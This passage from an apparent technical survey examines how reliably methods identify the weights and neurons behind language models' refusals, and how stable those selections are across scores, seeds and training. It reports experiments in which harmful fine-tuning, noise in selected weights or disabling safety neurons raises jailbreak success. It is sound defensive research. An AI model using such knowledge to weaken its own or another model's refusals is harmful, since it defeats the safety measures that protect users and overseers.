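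They also tried the reverse, mixing 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data, training the models, and then removing the part of the change that lay along the main safety directions. For the largest Qwen model, the mixed training had raised mathematics accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 and the average harm score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Across the models, harm scores and accuracy fell together when the main directions were removed, and accuracy fell more than it did when random directions were removed. A filter specific to safety would have lowered the harm score without reducing accuracy.

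A third experiment compared the changes with one another. Ponkshe and colleagues took the main directions of two changes, added up the squared cosines of the angles between every direction in one set and every direction in the other, and divided by the size of the smaller set:

subspace overlap = (sum of squared cosines) / (size of the smaller set)

The result is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces, it averages the larger subspace's dimension divided by the total number of dimensions, so larger subspaces overlap more by chance, as larger masks do. Harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. If safety had its own subspace, harmful training should overlap most with safety training, because the two push the same behaviour in opposite directions. In the models trained only on safe answers, the strongest overlap was between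 mathematics and safety training.

In this comparison, the mathematics and harmful changes both come from short fine-tuning runs on the same finished model, while the safety change starts from the base model. The first two may overlap only because they share a starting point. Harmful training might also bypass the refusal mechanism without reversing it, as Wei and colleagues suspect, in which case the harmful and safety changes wouldn't need to share directions even if safety had its own subspace. The projection experiments are more convincing because they measure behaviour and include random directions of equal size as a control.

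The results don't directly show whether a mask of individual weights is stable, since one direction can involve every weight in a matrix. But as in the subtraction results, the parts of the model that seemed most important for safety were also important for other tasks.

### Other checks of safety neurons

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds safety neurons with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe's input is how strongly each neuron responds to a prompt at the token that activates it most, and the method selects the neurons with unusually large positive weights in the probe. The harmful prompts for this step came from three collections. Training only the selected neurons to refuse requests from a fourth collection lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals,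 from 44.5% to 1.1% across ten text models. The selection was therefore useful beyond the prompts it came from, but this doesn't show that other prompts would have selected the same neurons.

Unlike an importance score, a probe finds neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a neuron can do that without contributing to the refusal. The harmless prompts in *NeST* are reasoning problems, so some selected neurons may respond to differences in style or subject that have little to do with harm. These differences would be similar for any collection of harmful requests, which would make the selection more stable.

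Which neurons a probe selects can also depend on the random seed used to train it, because the classifier has thousands of inputs. If two neurons respond almost identically, the probe can use either, and the seed may determine which one receives the large weight.

Jailbreaks provide a harder test of agreement because they vary more than direct requests. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies OLMoE, a model in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, process each token. The experts that seemed critical for safety under three types of jailbreak had pairwise overlaps of 0.31 to 0.38, about five times the 0.07 expected by chance. After correction for chance, the agreement is about 0.39 to 0.48. Any two types of attack share roughly half of their critical experts, so a developer who protected only the experts found with one attack would miss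 about half of those found with another.

Some researchers test whether the neurons they select also affect responses to new requests, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examines ten models that read both text and images, and identifies between 48 and 130 safety neurons in each, about 0.01% of the total. Disabling these neurons lowered refusals by 9% to 33% on requests like those used to find them. On 472 text requests of a different kind, the transfer ratio ranged from 0.09 to 1.88, so the effect carried over well in some models and hardly at all in others. In the models with the lowest ratios, disabling the neurons mostly removed the standard wording of refusals, so those neurons may have controlled how the model phrased a refusal more than whether it refused.

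The same experiments suggest why a single selection can be incomplete. In one Qwen model, after the first 76 neurons found were disabled, a second search found 22 more, and a third found seven. The later neurons seem to be backups whose effect was hidden while the first group was active. Two datasets could each identify a different part of the combined group, so both selections would be correct but incomplete.

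*NeuronFuzz* (2026) tries to remove unstable neurons before using the selection. It draws many random resamples of the training prompts, fits a linear classifier to each, and keeps the neurons with the largest coefficients. For each neuron it then computes two figures:

selection rate = runs that select the neuron / all runs

sign consistency = runs with the more common sign / runs that select the neuron

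The second figure excludes neurons that indicate harm in one resample and harmlessness in another. A neuron has to pass a threshold on both resamples to enter the final set. The same procedure would work for weight masks and would require little beyond repeating the scoring. But resampling one dataset shows only the variation within that dataset. Resampling PKU-SafeRLHF alone, for example, would not show how much the mask would change with requests from AdvBench.

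## Agreement between scoring methods

Even with the same model and calibration requests, the choice of score can change which weights are included in the mask. Papers tend to describe the selected weights as the model's safety-critical weights, whichever score they used. If different scores select different weights, that description partly reflects the scoring formula rather than the model.

Few studies have directly measured how well the scoring methods agree on language models. None seems to have compared gradient-times-weight, Wanda, Fisher and magnitude masks on one model at the small cutoffs common in safety work. But the formulas predict where the scores should agree, and a few published correlations allow rough estimates of how much.

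### What the formulas predict

At a single token, a weight's gradient is its input multiplied by the gradient at the output, so

gradient-times-weight score = |W| × |x| × |output gradient|

All the weights in a row share the same output gradient, so within a row this score ranks them by |W| × |x|, as Wanda does. For the same reason, the Fisher score and the drift-value rank the weights in a row by |x| alone, and so does Expected Safety Impact if σ is the same for the whole row. The table shows an invented row of three weights.

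| Weight | Size | Input | Size × input (Wanda, gradient-times-weight) | Input squared (Fisher, drift-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 9 |
| C | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 | 400 |

Ranking by size alone gives the order A, B, C. Wanda gives A, C, B, and the Fisher score gives C, B, A, the reverse of the ranking by size.

A real calibration set has thousands of tokens, so these matches are no longer exact. Wanda counts every token equally, while gradient-based scores give more influence to tokens with large output gradients. Wanda also leaves out the output gradient, so the scores differ further when weights are ranked across rows and layers. The main division should still be between scores that include the weight's size and scores that don't. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) notes that size alone can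 favour large weights that do nothing, while gradients alone can favour weights too small to have much effect.

Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT are more closely related. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) shows that all three minimise the same error in a matrix's output, under different assumptions about the inputs. Magnitude pruning treats all inputs as equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda uses their actual sizes but ignores correlations, and SparseGPT approximately accounts for both. The three should therefore agree well unless the inputs differ greatly in size or are strongly correlated.

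### Measured overlaps

*All-in-One* (2026) compared these three methods in layer 14 of two models. Wanda and magnitude pruning had an overlap of 0.917 in the weights they removed from Qwen3-4B and 0.942 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the Spearman correlations between their scores were 0.938 and 0.962. The overlaps between SparseGPT and magnitude pruning were slightly lower, at 0.910 and 0.925.

These overlaps are for the lowest-ranked weights, while a protection mask consists of the highest-ranked ones. If the logarithms of the scores are normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.938 implies that a 1% Wanda mask and a 1% magnitude mask share about 65% of their weights (an IoU of about 0.48). The real overlap could well be lower, because a few very large input features can determine which weights rank highest under Wanda while hardly affecting a correlation over millions of weights.

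Small disagreements between scoring methods can have large effects. In the original Wanda experiments, a LLaMA model with half its weights removed was about seven points more accurate when pruned with Wanda than when pruned by magnitude. If the two methods overlapped about as much there as in *All-in-One*, fewer than one in ten of the deleted weights accounted for that difference.

The same correlations suggest that Wanda agrees poorly with scores that leave out weight size. If weight size and input size vary independently, again with normally distributed logarithms, Wanda's correlation with a ranking by input size alone is only about 0.3. At Aguilar's 35.2% cutoff, a Wanda mask and an input-size mask would have an IoU of about 0.3, compared with 0.21 by chance.

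Before a LoRA adapter is trained, Wanda and a gradient score can select entirely different parameters. A new adapter consists of two matrices, A and B, and B normally starts at zero. This makes the gradient of every entry in A zero, so a gradient ranking selects only from B. Wanda's score is multiplied by the size of the weight, so it would be zero for every entry in B, and Wanda would select only from A. Because gradient rankings ignore A, *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses only B in its main comparison of gradient and random selection. A random mask drawn from both matrices would have changed the pool of parameters as well as the selection rule.

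Overlap figures from different papers may also need converting before they can be compared. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) defines the "mask equivalence" of two pruning methods as the number of weights that both set to zero, divided by all the weights in the model. The paper always compares models with half their weights pruned, so identical masks score 0.5 and random masks about 0.25. Reading a score of 0.45 as an IoU would badly underestimate the agreement, because the equivalent IoU is about 0.82.

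### Different names for one ranking

Scoring methods agreed much more closely in research on image networks. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) compared widely used criteria for removing filters, the units that detect local patterns in an image. Several of the criteria ranked the filters almost identically. Some also gave filters such similar scores that redundant filters could hardly be distinguished from useful ones. A filter's score combines many weights, which averages out differences between formulas, so this result is a poor guide to how closely the methods would agree on single weights.

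Sometimes the agreement is exact. Besides the drift-value, Aguilar proposes a score for whole neurons called removal-value:

removal-value = N × c / (E − c)

Here c is the neuron's capacity, the length of its vector of outgoing weights multiplied by its typical activity. N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is their total capacity. The formula always increases with c, so within a layer it ranks neurons exactly as capacity does. Combining the Wanda scores of each neuron's outgoing weights gives the same order. The rankings can differ only when they include neurons from several layers, because N and E vary between layers.

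There is a similar case in continual learning, the study of how networks learn tasks one after another. Besides the Fisher information, researchers use Synaptic Intelligence, which adds up how much each weight's movement lowered the loss during training, and Memory Aware Synapses, which measures how sensitive the network's output is to changes in each weight. Benzing (2022), in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, showed that both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

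Taking a square root doesn't change a ranking, so all three methods would freeze the same weights to the extent that the approximation holds. A graded penalty would still differ between methods, because when one weight's Fisher score is 100 times another's, the square root of its score is only ten times as large.

Benzing also found that a bias in how Synaptic Intelligence estimates importance explains both its performance and its link to the Fisher information. This bias is distinct from the quantity the method was designed to measure, so two methods can agree even when neither measures what its designers intended.

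### One name for several rankings

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports that published code computes the Fisher information in several ways and that papers rarely describe how they compute it. After comparing common versions, it concludes that a different computation would probably improve many reported results for elastic weight consolidation.

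One difference concerns which answers count. The exact calculation averages the squared gradient over every answer the model could give, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The empirical version uses only the answer recorded in the dataset. Suppose the model chooses between refusing and complying, and gives the recorded refusal probability p. A weight that shifts the model's preference for refusing at rate k then scores

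exact Fisher = k² × p × (1 − p)

empirical Fisher = k² × (1 − p)²

Suppose one weight has k = 4 and acts on a request that the model refuses with probability 0.99, and a second has k = 1 and acts on a request refused with probability 0.9. The first weight ranks higher on the exact score (0.158 against 0.09), but the second ranks higher on the empirical score (0.01 against 0.0016). Safety training makes a model confident about many refusals, and the empirical score is close to zero for the weights that contribute to the most confident ones.

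Implementations also differ in when they square the gradients. Some average the gradients over a batch and then square the result, which saves time but can reverse a ranking, as averaging first does for the gradient-times-weight score.

Different versions of a Fisher score can protect a model's old abilities equally well, even though they might select different weights. Aguilar's main version sums a weight's gradient over a whole prompt, then squares the sum. A second version averages the squared inputs and the squared output gradients separately over all token positions, then multiplies the two averages. When Aguilar used each version to choose which weights to freeze, accuracy on old abilities differed by about 0.003 on both Qwen models tested, which is less than one standard error.

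Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, compared the Fisher score with the absolute value of the average gradient. They used the scores to choose which few entries of a LoRA adapter to train, the reverse of freezing. The two scores are related by

average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

A parameter whose gradient is large but keeps changing sign gets a high Fisher score and a low average-gradient score. Even so, selecting parameters by either score usually led to similar results. For example, after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.2% of school mathematics problems with average-gradient selection and 86.3% with Fisher selection.

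Average-gradient and Fisher selection gave different results on one test of hard science questions. The test used a Qwen2.5-7B chat model after supervised training on reasoning examples with only 5,000 trainable entries. The model scored 43.3% with average-gradient selection and 31.1% with Fisher selection, which was about the same as before training. Random selection scored 41.1%.

Both scores selected most of their entries from the same types of matrices, mainly in the first five layers. Sehanobish and Lovering suggest that this may explain why the scores are usually similar. However, two scores can select entries from the same matrices and layers without having a high IoU.

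### Disturbing the selected weights

Qi and colleagues ran their noise test, which compares scores by their consequences, on Llama 3 8B and seven other models. They computed all the scores using requests from AdvBench and ran the tests on two other collections. The table shows attack success rates on one of these, HarmBench, after noise was added to 1% of the weights. "Gradient" is the absolute gradient alone, and "ESI" is Expected Safety Impact.

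| Model | No noise | Random | Gradient | Wanda | Gradient-times-weight | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B chat | 15.3% | 15.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B chat | 16.2% | 16.9% | 37.5% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B chat | 13.0% | 13.4% | 17.4% | 18.1% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3 30B chat (mixture of experts) | 3.2% | 3.5% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

In the two Llama models, the weights identified by each score affected refusals far more than random weights did. The difference between Wanda and gradient-times-weight on Llama 3 8B could by itself be sampling error, since a rate of about 37% on HarmBench's 400 text requests has a standard error of about 2.4 points. But gradient-times-weight did slightly better than Wanda in all eight models, so it probably has a small but real advantage. Expected Safety Impact's lead is much too large to be sampling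 error.

Judging from the effects of noise, the gradient-times-weight masks probably missed many of the weights that Expected Safety Impact ranked highest. On Llama 3 8B, noise in the top 0.1% by Expected Safety Impact raised attack success to 42.4%, more than noise in the top 1% by gradient-times-weight did. The same pattern appeared in all eight models, and in three of them even noise in the top 5% by gradient-times-weight had less effect than noise in the top 0.1% by Expected Safety Impact. If the larger selections had contained all of the smaller ones, disturbing them should have done at least as much damage. The extra noise could have offset some of the damage, but this is unlikely to have happened in every model.

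Two scoring methods can have similar effects even if they select different weights. Wanda and gradient-times-weight raised attack success on Llama 3 8B by almost the same amount, but they could have done so with largely different weights. Two versions of Expected Safety Impact with different judge models also had similar effects. After noise was added to 1% of the weights, attack success was 59.1% with one judge and 59.3% with the other. This shows that both rankings were useful, but they may still have differed.

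Expected Safety Impact replaces both the weight's size and the loss on a fixed refusal, and replacing the loss seems to matter more. The plain gradient score keeps the loss but leaves out the weight's size, and it did worse than gradient-times-weight in every model. The results for Qwen2.5-14B before safety training also fit this explanation. Attack success started at 55.1% and rose to 56.0% with gradient-times-weight, compared with 78.5% with Expected Safety Impact. A score based on the probability of a fixed refusal may be uninformative for a model that seldom refuses.

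The choice of disturbance could favour some scores over others. Wanda and gradient-times-weight estimate the effect of deleting a weight, but Qi and colleagues tested them with noise, without stating how large it was or whether they scaled it to the weights. Noise of a fixed size changes a large weight proportionally less, so it would disadvantage scores that favour large weights. Noise proportional to σ would match the assumption behind Expected Safety Impact. A test by deletion might therefore produce a different ranking.

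The test also does not show that a selection is specific to safety, because Qi and colleagues measured only attack success on the disturbed models. The high success rates probably do not reflect a general collapse, since a response counted as a success only if the judge gave it the highest of five grades, for fully carrying out the harmful request, and an incoherent model would rarely get that grade. But the same weights could also matter for following instructions of any kind.

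The test's main limitation as a guide to protection is that it disturbs the selected weights and leaves the others alone, whereas freezing a 1% mask fixes the selected weights and leaves the other 99% free to move. Suppose the selected 1% accounts for a third of the damage that fine-tuning would do to refusals. Disturbing those weights would have a large effect, but freezing them would still leave two thirds of the damage. A more relevant test would disturb everything outside the mask and check whether the model still refused. Even that would not fully reproduce fine-tuning, in which the weights move together in consistent directions.

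### Where the methods place safety

Different methods have located safety in middle layers, value matrices, experts, attention heads and neurons. Many of these claims concern units of different sizes, so they need not contradict each other.

Qi and colleagues found that in dense models, which use all their weights for every token, many of the highest-scoring weights were in the middle layers. These weights were especially common in the attention layers' value matrices, which produce the information that attention passes between positions. SafeLayer, which uses the model's internal activity instead of gradients, also identifies a block of middle layers. The two methods therefore roughly agree on depth, but this is only weak evidence that they would agree on individual weights.

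Claims about attention heads can also be compatible with claims about value matrices, because each head includes part of a value matrix. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which disabling a single attention head made a model's rate of harmful answers 16 times higher. A ranking of individual weights could overlook such a head if its importance is spread across many weights. Suppose one head has 1,000 weights that each score 1, and another has ten that score 50 and 990 that score zero. The first head ranks higher by total score, 1,000 to 500, but the ten highest-scoring weights are all in the second, and both rankings are correct because one ranks heads and the other ranks weights.

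Methods can also disagree because they search different parts of the model. Chen and colleagues looked for safety neurons only in the feed-forward blocks, so their method could not have found an attention head. SafeNeuron searches the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers and two of the three feed-forward matrices. A method that scores only attention heads will report important heads even if the feed-forward blocks contribute more.

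In mixture-of-experts models, Qi and colleagues found the highest scores in the feed-forward experts of the late layers. The same method had pointed to the middle layers in other models, so the contrast is between architectures. Part of the contrast may come from summing Expected Safety Impact over all the weights in a layer. Experts hold most of the weights in mixture-of-experts models, so they could have the largest total even if each of their weights mattered no more than a weight elsewhere. Summing wouldn't explain the shift from middle to late layers, since every layer has its own experts.

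Researchers looking for a real conflict would have to run two methods on the same model with the same requests and convert the results to a common unit. For example, they could rank the heads by the sum of their weight scores and compare this with a ranking by the effect of disabling each head. If one method still ranked layer 12 highest and the other layer 28, at least one would be wrong about which layer matters more for refusals.

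Researchers should also map the scores for an unrelated task on the same model. Without that comparison, the concentration of safety scores in value matrices could reflect how attention layers work in general. In Sehanobish and Lovering's mathematics experiments, which did not involve refusals, value matrices held 0.9% of the candidate parameters but supplied between 21% and 39% of the 10,000 that the average-gradient score selected. In many current models, several attention heads share one set of value weights, so each weight receives gradient from all of them, which may give it a high score on almost any task.

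## Agreement across training seeds

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Software generates these choices from a number called the seed, so researchers can vary only the randomness of a run by changing the seed. Networks trained from different random weights have hidden units in no common order, so researchers can directly compare only coarse features, such as the share of a mask that falls in each layer. Copies of one pretrained model start fine-tuning from identical weights and usually stay close to them, so researchers can meaningfully compare individual parameters.

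### Shuffled masks in untrained networks

Two groups tested in 2020 whether it matters which weights a pruning method keeps in an untrained network. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) scored the random starting weights of image classifiers, deleted the lowest-scoring ones and trained the rest. They then repeated the training after either randomly changing which weights were kept in each layer, but not how many, or keeping the same positions and drawing new starting values.

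Neither change reduced accuracy for the gradient-times-weight score or the three other methods tested, so the useful information in these masks was how many weights to keep in each layer. When Frankle and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring weights instead, accuracy with the gradient-times-weight score fell. Reversing the ranking also changes how many weights each layer keeps, so this drop is consistent with the shuffling result.

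Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, got the same result from shuffling. Accuracy also did not drop when they computed the scores on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the correct data. They also tested "random tickets", which keep randomly chosen weights without using the scores, with the number per layer set by a simple formula that decreases with depth. The table compares the test accuracy of random tickets and gradient-times-weight (SNIP) masks for ResNet32, an image classifier, on two collections of small photographs.

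| Weights deleted | SNIP, CIFAR-10 | Random ticket, CIFAR-10 | SNIP, CIFAR-100 | Random ticket, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 70.0% | 69.7% |
| 95% | 91.2% | 91.6% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| 98% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 48.0% | 60.1% |

The large gap in the last row probably arises because SNIP can leave some layers with hardly any weights. Random tickets partly depend on the older methods, since Su and colleagues based their formula on how many weights those methods kept in each layer.

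These results mean that two seeds could produce masks that overlap no more than expected by chance and still lead to equally good networks. The proportion of weights removed from each layer could also vary. On ResNet-20, one of Frankle and colleagues' methods removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and another removed over 60%, yet all the methods had accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

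### Why trained language models may differ

Before training, the weights in a layer are random draws from one distribution and have no function yet. Training after pruning can give a function to whichever weights remain. In a finished chat model, particular weights already contribute to refusals, and fine-tuning after freezing usually includes nothing that would rebuild those refusals in other weights.

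The shuffling test gives different results later in training. When Frankle and colleagues pruned partly trained networks by weight size, shuffling the masks began to reduce accuracy after roughly 5% to 16% of the normal training time, depending on the network. The gradient-times-weight score behaved similarly, though how much the specific weights mattered varied by network. At the end of training, shuffling its masks reduced accuracy clearly on one network, slightly on another and hardly at all on a third. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that shuffling also reduces accuracy when masks are found by a search method instead of by scoring. Insensitivity to shuffling therefore seems to be a weakness of scores computed on untrained networks, not a general property of masks.

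Chen and colleagues improved the safety of trained language models by copying in the activity of a safety-trained version of each model at 20,000 selected neurons. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect on safety, so in these models it mattered which neurons were chosen, not just how many were in each layer.

Many safety masks could not work just by selecting the right number of parameters in each layer. Wei and colleagues rank parameters row by row, which fixes that number in advance. If only the number mattered, their masks would be no better than random masks with the same number per layer.

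Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the outputs rather than the weights of language models pretrained from different seeds, measuring how much their next-token probabilities differed. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged, and then slowly converged again, although the smaller ones never completed the last phase. Similar outputs don't show that the models would have similar importance rankings.

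### BERT heads across fine-tuning seeds

In an early study of fine-tuning, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) found little agreement between seeds. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model with 144 attention heads, on nine language tasks with five seeds each. The seeds set the starting values of a new output layer, and the rest of the model always started from the same pretrained weights. They scored heads and feed-forward blocks with Michel and colleagues' gradient method, then gradually removed the lowest-scoring ones for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance.

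The method often kept different heads across the five seeds. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several selections, was between 0.15 and 0.32 depending on the task, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Prasanna and colleagues explain that most heads scored low at any given step, so the method could have removed many of them with about equal success. Step-by-step removal may also have amplified small differences, because each removal changes how much the model relies on what remains.

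For most tasks, the heads and blocks that survived pruning under all five seeds made up about 10% to 26% of the model's weights, yet a model reduced to these parts lost only about 10 points of performance on average. Random selections of heads and blocks mostly performed about as well as the original selections of the same size. When single weights were pruned by magnitude instead, random selections did worse than the original ones.

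BERT is small by current standards, and because it is given a new output layer, the seed has more influence than when a developer fine-tunes a finished chat model. The study is therefore better evidence that near-ties in importance scores produce unstable selections than of how unstable a current safety mask would be.

### Safety neurons across seeds

Chen and colleagues found far more agreement. They trained five models with different seeds, first on ordinary conversations and then for safety, and scored each neuron by how much the safety stage changed its activity. The overlap between models' top 20,000 neurons and the rank correlations were both above 95%. Those neurons made up 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, depending on the model, so the overlap expected by chance was also 2.9% to 5.7%. If the reported overlap is the share of top neurons in common, the IoU was at least 0.90, compared with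 0.01 to 0.03 by chance.

The training method probably explains part of this. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a factor that multiplies each neuron's activity. For their Llama 2 model, it trains about 350,000 numbers instead of nearly seven billion. All five models therefore share the same underlying neurons, and each factor has the same position in every model.

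The score could also favour neurons that are always very active. If training changes every neuron's activity by 2%, a neuron with a typical activity of 5 changes by 0.1, while one with a typical activity of 0.5 changes by only 0.01. The more active neuron would then rank higher under every seed, whether or not it matters more for safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their results.

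### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Larger experiments have compared the weights that change during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores or preferences for different answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that this training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights in a range of published models effectively unchanged, meaning that they moved by no more than 0.00001. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning changed most of the weights by more than that.

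They then used DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to train an eight-billion-parameter model twice, with only the seed differing between runs. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that one run changed, the other also changed 60.5%, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance.

Two later papers made similar comparisons but did not isolate the seed. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

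Most of these results are one-sided shares, so the table converts them to IoU. The last column corrects for chance with Nogueira and colleagues' measure, which for two selections is

agreement = 1 − d / (2 × k × (1 − k))

Here d is the share of all weights that changed in only one run, and k is the average share that changed per run. The last value for Zhu and colleagues assumes that all their runs changed the same number of weights.

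| Source | What differed between runs | Weights changed | IoU | Chance IoU | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Seed | 37% and 37% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Data | 37% and 15% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Seed, data and algorithm | 13% and 23% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Zhu and colleagues (one layer) | Data and algorithm | Over half | 0.55–0.60 | 0.37–0.47 | 0.30–0.37 |
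| Yu and colleagues | Data | 30% and 30% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Yu and colleagues | Teacher | 17% and 30% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Yu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning or distillation | 22% and 17% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

Every overlap is well above chance, but most of the corrected values are modest. The seed result comes from a single pair of runs and falls just below 0.40, Nogueira and colleagues' suggested cutoff for poor agreement. In Mukherjee and colleagues' comparisons, which used the same starting model and training method, agreement was lower when the data changed (0.17) than when only the seed changed (0.38). Part of that difference arises because training on one dataset changed far more weights than training on the other, which limits the corrected agreement between datasets to about 0.4. The remaining rows come from other models, so they can't be compared directly with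 these two.

### How number formats inflate the overlap

Part of this agreement comes from how computers store weights. The researchers compared models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.00012 for a weight of 0.03 and about 0.000015 for a weight of 0.003. A change of less than about half the gap usually rounds back to the old value, so the larger weight needs a change eight times as big to alter the stored value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes this effect in detail. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured it on a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of reinforcement learning and found that far more weights changed in the trainer's 32-bit copy than in the 16-bit version.

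Runs that begin from the same model have the same small weights, so those weights register changes in every run. The usual calculation of chance overlap ignores this. Yu and colleagues' comparison of two teachers allows a rough estimate of the effect. The first run changed 17% of all weights and the second changed 30%, but they changed about 62% and 68% of the smallest tenth. If the choice of weights were otherwise random, 41% of the weights changed in the first run would also have changed in the second. The usual calculation gives 30%, and the measured share was 78.5%. Separating the smallest tenth from the rest therefore explains nearly a quarter of the excess over the usual chance level, and a finer division by size would probably explain more.

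Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding makes the changes look sparser than they are, and show that the sparsity largely disappears at a higher learning rate. They argue that rounding is not the whole explanation and that the pretrained model also steers updates towards particular regions. To test this, they rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's behaviour. The overlap in updated positions with an unmodified run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. However, moving weights to new positions would reduce this overlap even if training changed the same weights, so the result is weaker evidence of steering than it first appears.

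A weight can change in every run without being important for the model's behaviour. Yu and colleagues used a simplified version of each matrix to mark the most influential tenth of its positions. In their main distillation run, about 5% of the visible changes fell in these positions, half the share expected by chance. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation may therefore consistently change weights that an importance score would rank low, so agreement about which weights change is weak evidence that importance rankings agree.

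### Protecting one fixed checkpoint

A developer who scores a finished model doesn't need to choose a training seed, and repeating the calculation with the same weights, examples and formula gives the same scores apart from small rounding differences. Agreement across seeds doesn't establish whether this model's mask is right. A separately trained model may rank its parameters differently even if this mask is correct, and the scores could agree across every seed because they share the same bias towards large or very active units.

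Agreement across seeds matters when a developer retrains the model and wants to reuse an old mask. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that reuse could work after light training from the same base model, while the BERT results are a reason to compute a new mask. The seed of the later fine-tuning run can also matter. A mask that preserves refusals in one run may do worse in another that sees the same examples in a different order, so a test of protection should include several runs.

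Some scoring methods, including NLSR, *NeST* and Chen and colleagues' method, involve training, so the seed can change the selection even when the protected model and the calibration examples stay the same. Developers who use these methods should repeat the scoring with several seeds and compare the resulting masks before freezing anything.

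## How importance changes while the model is trained

A static mask keeps the same weights frozen until fine-tuning ends. The other weights keep changing, so after a few thousand steps, recomputing the importance scores on the same examples might select a different set of weights. A mask that is refreshed during training follows these changes, but it protects an old behaviour only if the new scores still measure that behaviour.

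### Why a score goes out of date

Gradient-based scores describe the loss close to the current weights. A weight's gradient also depends on the other weights, so its score can change while the weight itself stays fixed. Suppose the output is a × b × input, where a and b are weights. Adding 0.01 to a changes the output by 0.01 × b × input. If training raises b from 0.5 to 1, the same change to a has twice the effect. Other things being equal, the gradient of a doubles and its Fisher score, which squares the gradient, quadruples.

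Scores based on input activity change too, because each layer's inputs come from the layers before it. Aguilar froze a selected set of feed-forward neurons in Qwen3-1.7B and traced the sources of change in their inputs. About half of the change came from the attention layers and a quarter from unfrozen neurons. The remaining quarter came from other frozen neurons, whose inputs had also changed.

A weight's importance score can change even when its role doesn't. Suppose the loss on an old behaviour depends on one weight as 2 × (w − 1)², and the weight starts at 1, where the slope is zero. If fine-tuning moves the weight to 1.1, the slope becomes 0.4, and any score based on gradients rises. But the second derivative is 4 at both points, so the behaviour is as sensitive to the weight as before, and the score has risen only because the model has already lost some of the behaviour.

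Even a newly computed importance score can mispredict the effect of larger weight changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the weights of agents trained to play a single Atari game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher scores did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the scores were informative. But noise restricted to changes that the scores rated as harmless did just as much damage as noise that mostly spared the high-scoring weights. They conclude that their method is over-confident about which weights are unimportant, and call its reliance on an estimate from a single point a significant weakness. A method that freezes only the weights rated important would leave those wrongly rated unimportant free to change.

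### How continual learning updates its scores

Researchers in continual learning met this problem early because their networks learn many tasks in a row, so the weights keep changing. In elastic weight consolidation, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compute the Fisher scores at each switch between tasks and penalise later movement of the weights away from their values at that point. In its basic form, the method stores a separate set of scores and old weight values for every task.

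Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, reduced this to one set of each. Their online version updates a running score after every task:

new running score = γ × old running score + score on the latest task

Here γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, the first task's scores count for 35% of their original size after ten more tasks. The penalty also ties each weight to its value after the most recent task, not to its values after older tasks. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that the network remembers older tasks less well as a result. They regard some gradual forgetting as useful, because a network of fixed size needs room for new tasks. A developer protecting refusals would not want the protection to fade.

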